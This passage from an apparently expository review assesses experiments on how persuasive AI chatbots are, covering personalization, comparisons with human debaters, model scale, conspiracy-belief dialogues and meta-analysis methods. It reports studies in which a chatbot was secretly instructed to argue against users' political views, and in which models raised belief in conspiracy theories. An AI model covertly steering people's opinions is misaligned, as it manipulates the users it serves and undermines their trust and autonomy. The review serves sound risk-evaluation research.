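Another group spent the eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07), mainly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of this group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But this doesn't fully explain the small effect, since the estimate was still only 0.07 standard deviations among people who received at least one persuasive conversation because of the secret instructions. A passing remark in a chat about something else is much less persuasive than a conversation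 devoted to persuasion.

There is very strong evidence that a dedicated conversation with an AI model shifts political opinions, because independent teams have found this effect across different models, issues and countries. The size of the shift varied widely, from 1.5 points for likely Harris voters to about 10 for Canadian and Polish voters, so a single figure for a model's persuasiveness means little without the topic and the audience.

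### Personalization adds little in the larger studies

Small studies made personalization look like one of the main dangers of AI persuasion. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or moral values. Across seven studies averaging about 255 people each (1,788 in total), personalized messages were more influential than generic ones. The messages covered subjects from consumer products to climate action, and participants mostly rated how persuasive they found them.

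*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured the opinions of 900 American participants before and after a live debate with either a person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, including age, gender, education and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them 64.4% of the time, with an interval from 56% to 72%. This is equivalent to 81% higher odds of the participant ending with higher agreement, with an interval from 26% to 161%.

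The 64.4% figure compares GPT-4 given personal details with humans who weren't given them, so it doesn't measure what personalization adds. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details. Without them, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans, but that doesn't show that the details made it more persuasive.

The published interval gives a rough idea of how small a benefit the study could have detected. An odds ratio's standard error is calculated on the logarithmic scale, and here it is

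(ln 2.61 − ln 1.26)/3.92 = 0.19.

If the comparison between the two GPT-4 conditions was about as precise, the study could have reliably detected an effect of personalization only if it raised the odds by about 70% or more (a minimum detectable odds ratio of e^(2.8 × 0.19), or about 1.7).

The larger studies found no benefit from personalization close to that size. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, some of them personalized using the recipient's demographic and political details. Personalized messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and generic ones by 6.2. The p-value of 0.226 implies an interval for the benefit of personalization from about −3.6 to 0.8 points. A benefit of 2 or 3 points is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a benefit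 of half a point.

The UK study was precise enough to detect even that, and it estimated the effect at 0.43 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 27, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.03. A study as precise as Salvi and colleagues' would detect such an effect only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would report an effect when none existed. The statistically significant estimates from such a study would average an odds ratio of about 1.5, and about a third of them would point in the wrong direction.

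Defenders of personalization can argue, with some justification, that the large studies don't refute the small ones because they personalized messages differently. None of the large studies exactly repeated either of the small ones. Matz and colleagues used psychological traits, while the large political studies mostly used demographic details and opinions. Tailoring a message to extraverts may also work better for selling shampoo than for changing views on immigration policy.

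But Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods of personalizing the messages. They gave some models the person's initial rating and reasons, trained others on conversations labelled with nine further personal and political details, and used a separate system to choose the replies most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. If the choice of method mattered a great deal, at least one would probably have stood out.

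Personalizing with advance information may also add little because a model can learn what a person thinks from their first few replies and answer accordingly. The "unpersonalized" condition therefore already contains a lot of personalization. Results from *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. In two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, a model tailored its information to each person's claims, and in some conversations it also appealed to their values. Both kinds of conversation reduced belief in election fraud, with no significant difference between them.

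The claim that personal data makes a political chatbot much more persuasive has therefore not held up, though such data probably helps a little. The evidence from psychological profiles is still too limited for a firm conclusion, especially since people may rate a message as persuasive because it feels relevant to them, without changing their minds.

### Models now beat paid humans in text

In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 888 people answered questions that each had two answer choices. Some worked alone, and others chatted with Claude or a human persuader who argued for the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The researchers then ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people chose the persuader's answer when the persuader was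 a model rather than a human. The DeepSeek intervals are calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

| Answer the persuader argued for | Lead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lead of DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) | 3.2 (−0.3 to 6.7) |
| Correct answers | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) | 2.1 (−0.9 to 5.1) |
| Incorrect answers | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) | 6.5 (1.4 to 11.6) |

DeepSeek's lead over people was statistically significant only for deceptive persuasion, meaning arguments for incorrect answers. This doesn't establish that the model was better than people only at deceptive persuasion. The leads for deceptive and truthful persuasion differ by 4.4 points, and if their errors are roughly independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −1.5 to 10, which includes zero. Honest human persuaders also succeeded 90% of the time, which left DeepSeek little room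 to do better.

A more basic weakness of the follow-up is that its comparison between DeepSeek and humans wasn't randomized. The follow-up included no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the question types that both experiments shared. A later analysis in the same paper, also limited to shared question types, put DeepSeek 0.75 points behind the humans overall instead of 3.2 points ahead. An estimate that changes by about 4 points between analyses is weak evidence for either a successful or a failed replication.

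Claude's lead also depended on the length of the quiz. It began at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each question, mostly because people became harder to deceive. The human persuaders showed no such decline. A three-question quiz would have shown a much larger lead for Claude, and a quiz longer than the one used might have shown a smaller lead.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported a much tougher test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People and models tried to change strangers' opinions on UK policies. The researchers randomly assigned each listener to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chat about a non-political topic. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had at least reached the semifinals of a major international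 competition, including four world champions. The top performers in the expert groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
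| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters chose the issues, and before the coached round they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching raised their effect by an estimated 1 point, but the interval, −0.5 to 2.5, includes zero. The small number of canvassers adds little uncertainty, because individual persuaders in the same group differed little. If the canvassers' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the estimate the researchers used for the debaters, then sampling only 19 canvassers adds a standard error of 0.16 points.

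The coached debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). That result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for a safety rating, because someone running an influence campaign has no reason to slow the model down.

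In both research projects, models were more persuasive than paid humans, but the proposed explanations differ. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage was associated with words of total certainty, such as "completely". In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and accounting for them didn't reduce its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. The researchers didn't assign either feature at random, so both explanations are tentative.

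In the last experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI outperformed the canvassers here too, raising about 15 pence more per person (11 to 18). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated, so a model's ranking on one may not predict its ranking on the other.

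The claim that models persuade better than paid humans is now well supported for text conversations between strangers. Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin worked on both projects, so a fully independent test would still help. The claim may not hold for speech, where a model can't deliver 300 words at once. People were more persuasive than GPT-4o in OpenAI's 2024 voice trial.

### Larger models persuade better, but training can matter more

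The first large test of how model size affects persuasion used static messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and a partly different team tested 720 messages on ten US political issues, written by 24 models, in a trial with 25,982 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but with sharply diminishing gains. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model can do both.

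In the UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same question with conversations. They measured size by the amount of computing used to train each model, relying on outside estimates when developers keep this secret. Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25).

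Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size is therefore a poor guide to which commercial model is most persuasive. Grok-3 had the highest estimated training compute of all the models, yet it moved opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o. Size may still matter for commercial models, because the interval includes the gain measured in the open ones.

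Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect. The researchers built a second model to predict how far each reply would move the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9. A tenfold increase in computing adds 1.83 points, so achieving the same gain by scaling alone would take roughly 50 times as much computing.

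The method worked less well on commercial models. It changed their effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment and added 0.80 in the third. The average gain of 0.63 points is statistically significant but much smaller than the 2.3-point gain for open models. The evidence that cheap, specially trained persuaders are a danger is therefore stronger for open models than for the best commercial ones.

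Chen and colleagues independently checked the differences between companies' models. In their first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 one of the smallest on both issues. Claude's lead over Grok was 3.6 percentage points on immigration and 3.2 on the minimum wage. Each lead has borderline statistical significance on its own, but together they are fairly clear evidence of a difference. Two teams have therefore found Grok relatively unpersuasive, although they tested different versions of the model.

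The same experiment also closely repeated another test from the UK study, which had found that instructing models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive. Chen and colleagues copied the instruction word for word but used newer models. Averaged over their two issues, the instruction changed the persuasive effect by an estimated −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from about −2.1 to 1.7. A 27% improvement would have been about 4 points. With GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

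Two issues are a small sample compared with 707, so the original result may still hold on average across political issues. But the best instruction for one model can be a bad one for another, so a developer who tests a new model only with the instruction that worked best on an old one may underestimate how persuasive the new model can be.

### Dialogues reduce belief in conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory for three rounds or chatted about something neutral. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale after the arguments than after the neutral chat, and the reduction was still there two months later. The second experiment changed a few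 details and found a reduction of 12.3 points. The two results differ by slightly more than chance alone would usually produce.

In 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the public dataset contained extra rows caused by a coding error, and that the analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described them. The researchers supplied a corrected analysis and say its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still checking this when it published the notice, so the exact 2024 figures are provisional.

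The best evidence that the effect is real comes from two more experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The second used GPT-5.2 and included a control group. The table compares its results with the original ones.

| Experiment | Model | Reduction compared with control chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) |
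| 2024, second experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| 2024, less attentive participants | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0 (5.9 to 16.1) |
| 2026, full dialogue | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 (9.7 to 16.5) |
| 2026, single tailored message | GPT-5.2 | 10.3 (6.9 to 13.7) |

In the 2026 study, 5.1% of participants dropped out of the dialogue, compared with 2.4% who dropped out of the control chat. This could exaggerate the effect if the people who left the dialogue were less likely to change their minds. But when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the reduction in belief was still 12.5 points. Participants gave these ratings immediately after the conversation, so the study confirms that belief falls but not that the drop lasts.

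The 13-point reduction equals 0.88 standard deviations, which counts as large. This is partly because the researchers accepted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so initial ratings varied less than political opinions usually do. With the standard deviation of 27 points assumed for political opinions, the same reduction would be only about 0.5 standard deviations. The effects in the conspiracy trials therefore look larger relative to those in political trials when measured in standard deviations than when measured in points.

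The first 2026 experiment used GPT-4 and followed the original procedure closely, but had no neutral-chat group. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version (8.7 to 13.1). The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Telling the model to persuade without facts or reasoning made the drop 7.2 points smaller. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them, presenting the conversation as a debate and asking for shorter replies made no clear difference. Each of these comparisons had 80% power only for differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the researchers could have missed a weakening of a few points from any of the changes.

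In the second experiment, the dialogue reduced belief by 8.3 points more among women than among men (confidence interval 2.8 to 13.9, p = 0.003). The researchers found no such difference in their other 2026 experiment or in either of the main experiments from 2024. They had tested many characteristics, which makes it easy for a subgroup difference to appear by chance, and this one may well have been due to chance.

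Other trials have extended the main finding to new beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and found a substantial reduction in belief. Hopkins and colleagues also found reductions in their trials on election-fraud beliefs. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports similar success against theories that were still emerging.

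Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on the original study and on the antisemitism and election-fraud trials. Shared methods make the results easier to compare, but a flaw in those methods could affect them all. In the Retraction Watch article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College. That is encouraging, but the article gives no sample sizes or estimates. The reduction is well established, and published trials by unconnected teams would make its size more certain.

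Chatbots do not necessarily lead people towards the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had models argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, a danger that a trial of debunking alone would have missed. Participants also trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

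## What do the pooled results show?

In the experiments pooled so far, language models were on average about as persuasive as people, or slightly more so. This average is a poor predictor of how persuasive the next model will be, because results vary a lot between experiments and most of the pooled models are several generations old. Even a model that is only as persuasive as people can change many minds.

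### How a random-effects average works

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies. Because the studies use different scales, researchers first express each result in standard deviations, often as Hedges' g, which includes a minor correction for small samples. An AI lead of g = 0.1 over humans is 2.7 points out of 100, using the earlier standard deviation of 27 points.

The simplest average weights each estimate by one divided by its sampling variance. When N people are split equally between two groups, the variance of g is about 4/N, so a trial with 4,511 people counts 15 times as much as a trial with 300. This weighting makes sense if every study measures the same true effect, but persuasion studies differ in model, topic and format, so their true effects probably differ too.

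A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this. It assumes that true effects vary around an average with a standard deviation of τ (tau), and gives study i the weight

wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²),

where vᵢ is the study's sampling variance. The pooled estimate is Σwᵢgᵢ/Σwᵢ, and its standard error is 1/√Σwᵢ. If τ is 0.1, the trial with 4,511 people gets a weight of 92 and the trial with 300 gets 43, so the larger one counts only about twice as much. A huge trial measures its own effect very precisely, but it is still only one setting out of many.

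I² is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from true differences rather than sampling error:

I² = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s² is the sampling variance of a typical study. People often read I² as a measure of how much effects vary, but it also depends on the size of the studies. If every study recruited ten times as many people, an I² of 76% would rise to 97% without any change in the true effects.

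For a decision about a new model, the prediction interval is more useful. A confidence interval shows where the average effect probably lies, whereas a prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, comparable study probably lies. With k estimates, a standard formula is

pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the pooled estimate and t is slightly larger than the usual 1.96, because the researchers have to estimate τ from only k results. Medical researchers sometimes publish both intervals. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an average change in symptoms of −0.46 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from −1.02 to 0.10, but the prediction interval ran from −1.50 to 0.58. The next chatbot could help a great deal or make people somewhat worse.

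### Seven publications and no average difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, searched five databases for experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. After removing 87 duplicates from the 199 records they found, they rejected 63 on title and abstract, 38 because of their methods, and 4 because their authors did not supply enough data to calculate an effect. That left 7 publications, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates.

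The pooled estimate was g = 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On the 100-point scale, that is a lead of about half a point, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.5. I² was 76%.

Hölbling and colleagues do not report τ, but their other numbers reveal it. With the participant numbers they list, the typical sampling variance is about 0.0031, so an I² of 76% implies a τ² of 0.0031 × 0.76/0.24, or 0.0098. That makes τ about 0.1. As a check, putting τ = 0.1 into the formula for the weights gives a standard error of 0.036, which reproduces the width of the published confidence interval almost exactly. The prediction interval is then

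0.02 ± 2.23 × √(0.1² + 0.036²) = −0.22 to 0.26.

The next comparison could show anything from a human lead of 6 points to an AI lead of 7. The model's true lead has nearly a one in four chance of exceeding 0.1, even though the average is close to zero. A developer who read only the confidence interval would think a lead of that size was almost impossible.

Even this range is uncertain, because 12 estimates are too few to measure τ well. A rough calculation that treats the estimates as equally precise gives an interval for τ from 0.06 to 0.19. The prediction interval would run from −0.12 to 0.16 if τ were 0.06, and from −0.42 to 0.46 if τ were 0.19.

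The result also depends on which studies the pool includes. Adding the four papers left out for insufficient data would have increased it from seven publications to eleven. The pool also omits *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, although that trial also tested messages written by human researchers and had more participants (25,982) than all seven publications combined.

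The 12 estimates measure different things, including changes in attitude, answers to quiz questions, intentions to act, and ratings of how effective a message seemed. Where a study offered several measures, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, but the average can still change just because the mix of measures does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no significant correlation between a chatbot's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing it. The paper's two studies compared only 15 and 8 experimental conditions, so correlations below about 0.5 and 0.7, respectively, would not have been significant, though a strong correlation would probably have been detected.

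### Are the 12 estimates independent?

Hölbling and colleagues treat the 12 estimates as independent, although five of the publications supplied two each. Some pairs clearly come from different participants. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, for example, compared AI messages with human ones in two separate studies.

The doubtful pair of estimates comes from Salvi and colleagues' study of debates with GPT-4. Each estimate has 300 participants, and the two differ only in whether GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent. Hölbling and colleagues don't report whether both use the same human debates for comparison. If they do, one unusually weak set of human debaters would raise both estimates. With 150 people in each group, the errors would correlate at 0.5, and the standard error of the pair's average would be 0.10 instead of 0.08. The pair has about 11% of the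 total weight, so the standard error of the overall average would rise by only about 2%.

Shared methods could matter more, because two experiments by the same team usually use similar prompts, measures and participants, and so may have similar true effects. If experiments from the same publication had identical true effects, the standard error of the overall average would rise from 0.036 to about 0.045, and the confidence interval would widen to between −0.07 and 0.11. The average would still be close to zero, but the evidence for it would amount to seven results rather than twelve.

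### Two tests for missing studies

Hölbling and colleagues used two common methods to look for publication bias, and got different answers. One was Egger's test, which regresses the studies' estimates on their standard errors to check whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones. The slope differed from zero (p = 0.018), as would be expected if small studies were published only when their effects were large.

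Trim-and-fill ranks the estimates by their distance from the average and uses the ranks on each side to estimate how many studies are missing. It then removes that many extreme estimates from the fuller side, recalculates the centre, restores the removed estimates, and adds a mirror image of each to stand in for the missing studies. It added none here.

One outlier probably explains the disagreement. Hölbling and colleagues note that the estimates look mostly symmetrical except for one small study with a very high effect, the debates in which GPT-4 had personal details. An estimate that extreme can tilt a regression line through 12 points, but it has less effect on a ranking, where it is the furthest from the centre and would have the same rank if it were twice as far away.

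They conclude that the risk of publication bias is low, but trim-and-fill cannot support that conclusion here. Both methods look for departures from a funnel shape, in which small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster around a single value. With τ = 0.1, there is hardly a funnel to examine. Sampling error alone would give estimates a standard deviation of 0.115 in the smallest studies and 0.030 in the largest, but variation in true effects raises these to 0.153 and 0.104.

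The small studies also differ from the large ones in model and format. The smallest are debates with GPT-4, while the three largest estimates come from GPT-3 propaganda and political chats with Claude. A significant Egger's test could therefore reflect these differences even if no studies are missing.

Neither method would detect a bias against publishing ties. "AI beats humans" and "humans beat AI" are both more exciting titles than one reporting a tie. If researchers left ties unpublished, the funnel plot would have a gap in the middle but still be symmetric. The average could stay close to the truth while τ came out too high.

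### Why GPT-3 seemed to beat GPT-4

Hölbling and colleagues next tested whether the model family, the format (a chat or a static message) or the subject explained why results varied. None of the three made a significant difference by itself. When they put all three into one regression, with five predictors and a baseline, all five predictors became significant, τ² fell by 82%, and the remaining I² was 36%. In this regression, GPT-3 models did better against humans than GPT-4 models, by 0.22 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.42).

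That would be an odd finding about GPT-3, and the list of studies shows where it came from. The last column below gives the sum of each publication's reported coefficients.

| Experiments | Model | Format | Subject | Participants | AI lead implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Claude 3.5 | Chat | Other | 708 | −0.07 |
| Political chats | Claude 3.7 | Chat | Politics | 8,411 | −0.02 |
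| Debates | GPT-4 | Chat | Politics | 600 | 0.22 |
| Stories | GPT-4 | Static | Health | 734 | −0.05 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Static | Other | 4,116 | −0.10 |
| Vaccine messages | GPT-3 | Static | Health | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| Policy messages | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Static | Politics | 1,608 | −0.05 |

The regression has six adjustable numbers to fit seven publications, no two of which have the same combination of features, so it is almost bound to fit well. Only the stories and the vaccine messages match in format and subject but differ between GPT-4 and GPT-3. Because of how the other rows overlap, they contribute nothing to that comparison, so GPT-3's advantage is just one paper's result minus another's: 0.17 − (−0.05) = 0.22. In the vaccine paper, people rated how effective the messages seemed, whereas the stories paper measured support for policies and intentions to act.

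The small amount of unexplained variation (the low I²) is very weak evidence that model, format and subject explain why different teams' results differ. The regression fits six numbers to twelve estimates, which leaves six independent pieces of information about how well it fits. Five of those are comparisons between two estimates from the same publication, which have identical values on every predictor. The low I² therefore mainly shows that estimates from the same team tend to be similar.

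The coefficients also lead to strange predictions. The baseline of 0.44 implies that GPT-4 would easily beat humans in chats about health, but none of the seven publications tested that combination. For the quiz, the coefficients imply a slight human lead, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet actually led by 7.6 percentage points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Either the regression fits the quiz experiment badly, or it used an estimate that differs from the experiment's main result.

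Hölbling and colleagues warn that the regression may be overfitted: it may describe chance features of these particular studies instead of a pattern that would recur. An earlier version of their analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, supports the warning. It had 8 studies, 20,184 participants and again 12 estimates. The average was almost the same (g = 0.01), and the combined regression explained 84% of the variance. But the remaining I² was 14%, less than half the later figure. A modest change in the set of studies therefore made a big difference to how complete the explanation looked.

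Testing many models in one trial avoids most of this problem. In the trial of static messages, all 24 models wrote in the same format about the same ten issues, so differences in format or subject could not be mistaken for differences between models.

### Older and newer pools

An earlier and much larger meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI was as persuasive as humans overall but worse at changing what people intended to do. AI and humans did not differ significantly in their effect on actual behaviour. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the article came out in August 2023, too early to include much evidence on modern chatbots. This result and the 2025 one therefore don't measure the same thing, and together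 they don't show that AI persuasion stood still.

The newest pooled estimate favours AI, with an average of g = 0.143 (confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226) and an I² of 88%. It comes from *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), which describes a team of AI agents that searches for studies, extracts their results and runs a meta-analysis. In July 2026 the system pooled 20 estimates from 8 studies in about half an hour, using roughly $1.50 of computing. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 analysis that served as the benchmark.

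Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the two analyses as broadly in agreement because their averages differ by 0.12, within the 0.20 they allow. That tolerance is too generous for judging persuasion risk, because 0.20 equals 5.4 points out of 100, which is more than AI's lead over elite debaters in 2026. The confidence intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093, and just one of the analyses finds a significant AI lead.

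The change doesn't show that models improved between the two searches. Only five of the eight studies were in the earlier pool. Of the three additions, one was new, one was a preprint from a site the earlier search hadn't covered, and one was about which messages people preferred. The lead researcher of the 2025 analysis judged that last study irrelevant. The question given to the system was also broader, allowing comparisons with any message not written by a language model.

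The two analyses don't agree closely about the same experiments. The correlation was 0.69 across the seven estimates that Taherinezhad and colleagues could match, but with so few pairs, the confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.95. The automated analysis puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over humans at 0.39, based on two estimates. That is more than twice the lead found in the quiz experiment, so readers have reason to check how the system extracted those numbers before relying on the average.

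The differences between topics are also large. The automated analysis found an AI lead of 0.33 in general persuasion and 0.18 in politics, but −0.02 in health. If its 20 estimates were equally precise, τ would be about 0.18 and the prediction interval would run from −0.24 to 0.53. The newer average is significantly above zero, but the next result is even harder to predict from it than from the older average.

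Another 2026 meta-analysis, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, combined 32 estimates from its own two experiments and found that warning people about AI persuasion reduced the persuasive effect by 48% (37% to 60%). The estimates varied less than chance alone would usually produce. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of their spread, was 17.7, whereas it would average 31 for independent estimates of a single true effect. Perhaps some of the estimates shared a comparison group and so rose and fell together. Consistent results across one team's conditions are encouraging, but they don't show how well the warnings would work in another team's experiment.

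### What an average can say about a new model

An average near zero in these comparisons means that AI matched the human persuaders, but how persuasive that makes it depends on who those humans were. In the 2026 contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, coached debaters moved opinion about twice as far as ordinary online workers did, but a model that tied with either group would get g = 0. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* compared AI with laypeople, so the AI had a fairly low standard to match.

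The prediction interval also applies only to new studies that resemble the old ones. The most recent model in the 2025 pool was Claude 3.7. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, the lead over online workers was 8.2 points, or about 0.30 standard deviations, which is above the interval's upper limit of 0.26. The lead over elite debaters was 0.17, which is inside the interval. Better models may explain part of the higher figure, and format probably explains part of it too. Seven of the 12 pooled estimates came from static messages of under 500 words, and most of those were under 200. The newer models' lead over coached debaters depended on writing much more, and much faster, than people can.

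For someone rating a new model, the variation between studies is therefore more informative than the average. Suppose a developer runs a very large trial on one topic, in one format, and finds that its model is exactly as persuasive as humans. If true effects vary between settings with a τ of 0.1, the model's lead in another setting will typically differ from that result by 0.1 × √2, or 0.14 standard deviations. That is nearly 4 points on the 100-point scale. The 95% range extends about 7.5 points either way, and recruiting more people for the first trial would not narrow it.

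## What errors remain however many people take part?

Recruiting more people reduces random error, which comes from chance in who joins a trial and which group they are assigned to. It doesn't reduce bias, an error that pushes the result in the same direction every time researchers repeat the trial. The largest AI persuasion trials have so little random error that bias is probably their main problem. Biases can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, so a single safety margin can't correct for them all.

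### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose a model's true effect is 7 points, just below the invented trial's danger line of 8, and a design flaw adds 2 points to every estimate. The table shows typical results for trials of different sizes, assuming the same spread of opinion as before and adjustment for first ratings.

| People per group | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true 7 points |
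|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 5.8 to 12.2 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 7.6 to 10.4 | 21% |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 8.4 to 9.6 | under 0.01% |
| 40,000 | 0.1 | 8.8 to 9.2 | practically zero |

Only the smallest trial is likely to produce an interval that includes the true effect. The largest would lead a developer to treat a harmless model as dangerous with great confidence. If the flaw lowered the measured effect by 2 points instead of raising it, the same trial would lead the developer to clear a dangerous model whose true effect was 9 points.

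The typical total error is √(bias² + standard error²). With 200 people per group, it is √(2² + 1.6²) = 2.6 points. With 40,000 per group, it is 2.0 points, so recruiting 200 times as many people removes less than a quarter of the error.

Comparing two models in one trial cancels any bias that affects both estimates equally, such as one that adds 2 points to each. If a bias affects one model more than the other, the unequal part remains in the difference between them.

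### Participants who aren't people

Most of these trials recruit from online panels such as Prolific. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys much as a person would, and argues in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

Bots can lower or raise the effect measured in a persuasion trial, depending on the kind of bot. A simple script clicks the same answers whatever the model argues, so it lowers the average. If 16% of participants are scripts, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 0.84 × 10 = 8.4 points. An AI agent might read the arguments and be persuaded too easily. If 16% of participants are agents whose answers shift by 30 points, the measured effect is 0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × 30 = 13.2 points.

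The 16% figure comes from an audit of 13 survey companies, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* At 12 of the companies, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At the other, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged answers were mostly of poor quality, which suggests that old-fashioned scripts wrote them. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the same survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure.

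If fewer than 1% of participants are bots, they change a 10-point effect by only 0.1 or 0.2 points in these examples. But Prolific paid for the audit and built the detection tool. The tool flagged all 125 surveys that the researchers had AI systems complete and none of the 124 that humans completed. This is good evidence that it can detect the five systems tested, but not that it can detect an agent designed to escape detection. Westwood also objects that outsiders can't examine the tool.

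Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that warnings like Westwood's overstate the problem and treat separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific and also led the audit, so the reply and the audit aren't independent. Dishonest humans may be the bigger problem for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that many supposed bots are people abroad who speak little English and fill in surveys for money. They too would shrink the measured persuasion effect, because they can't follow the arguments.

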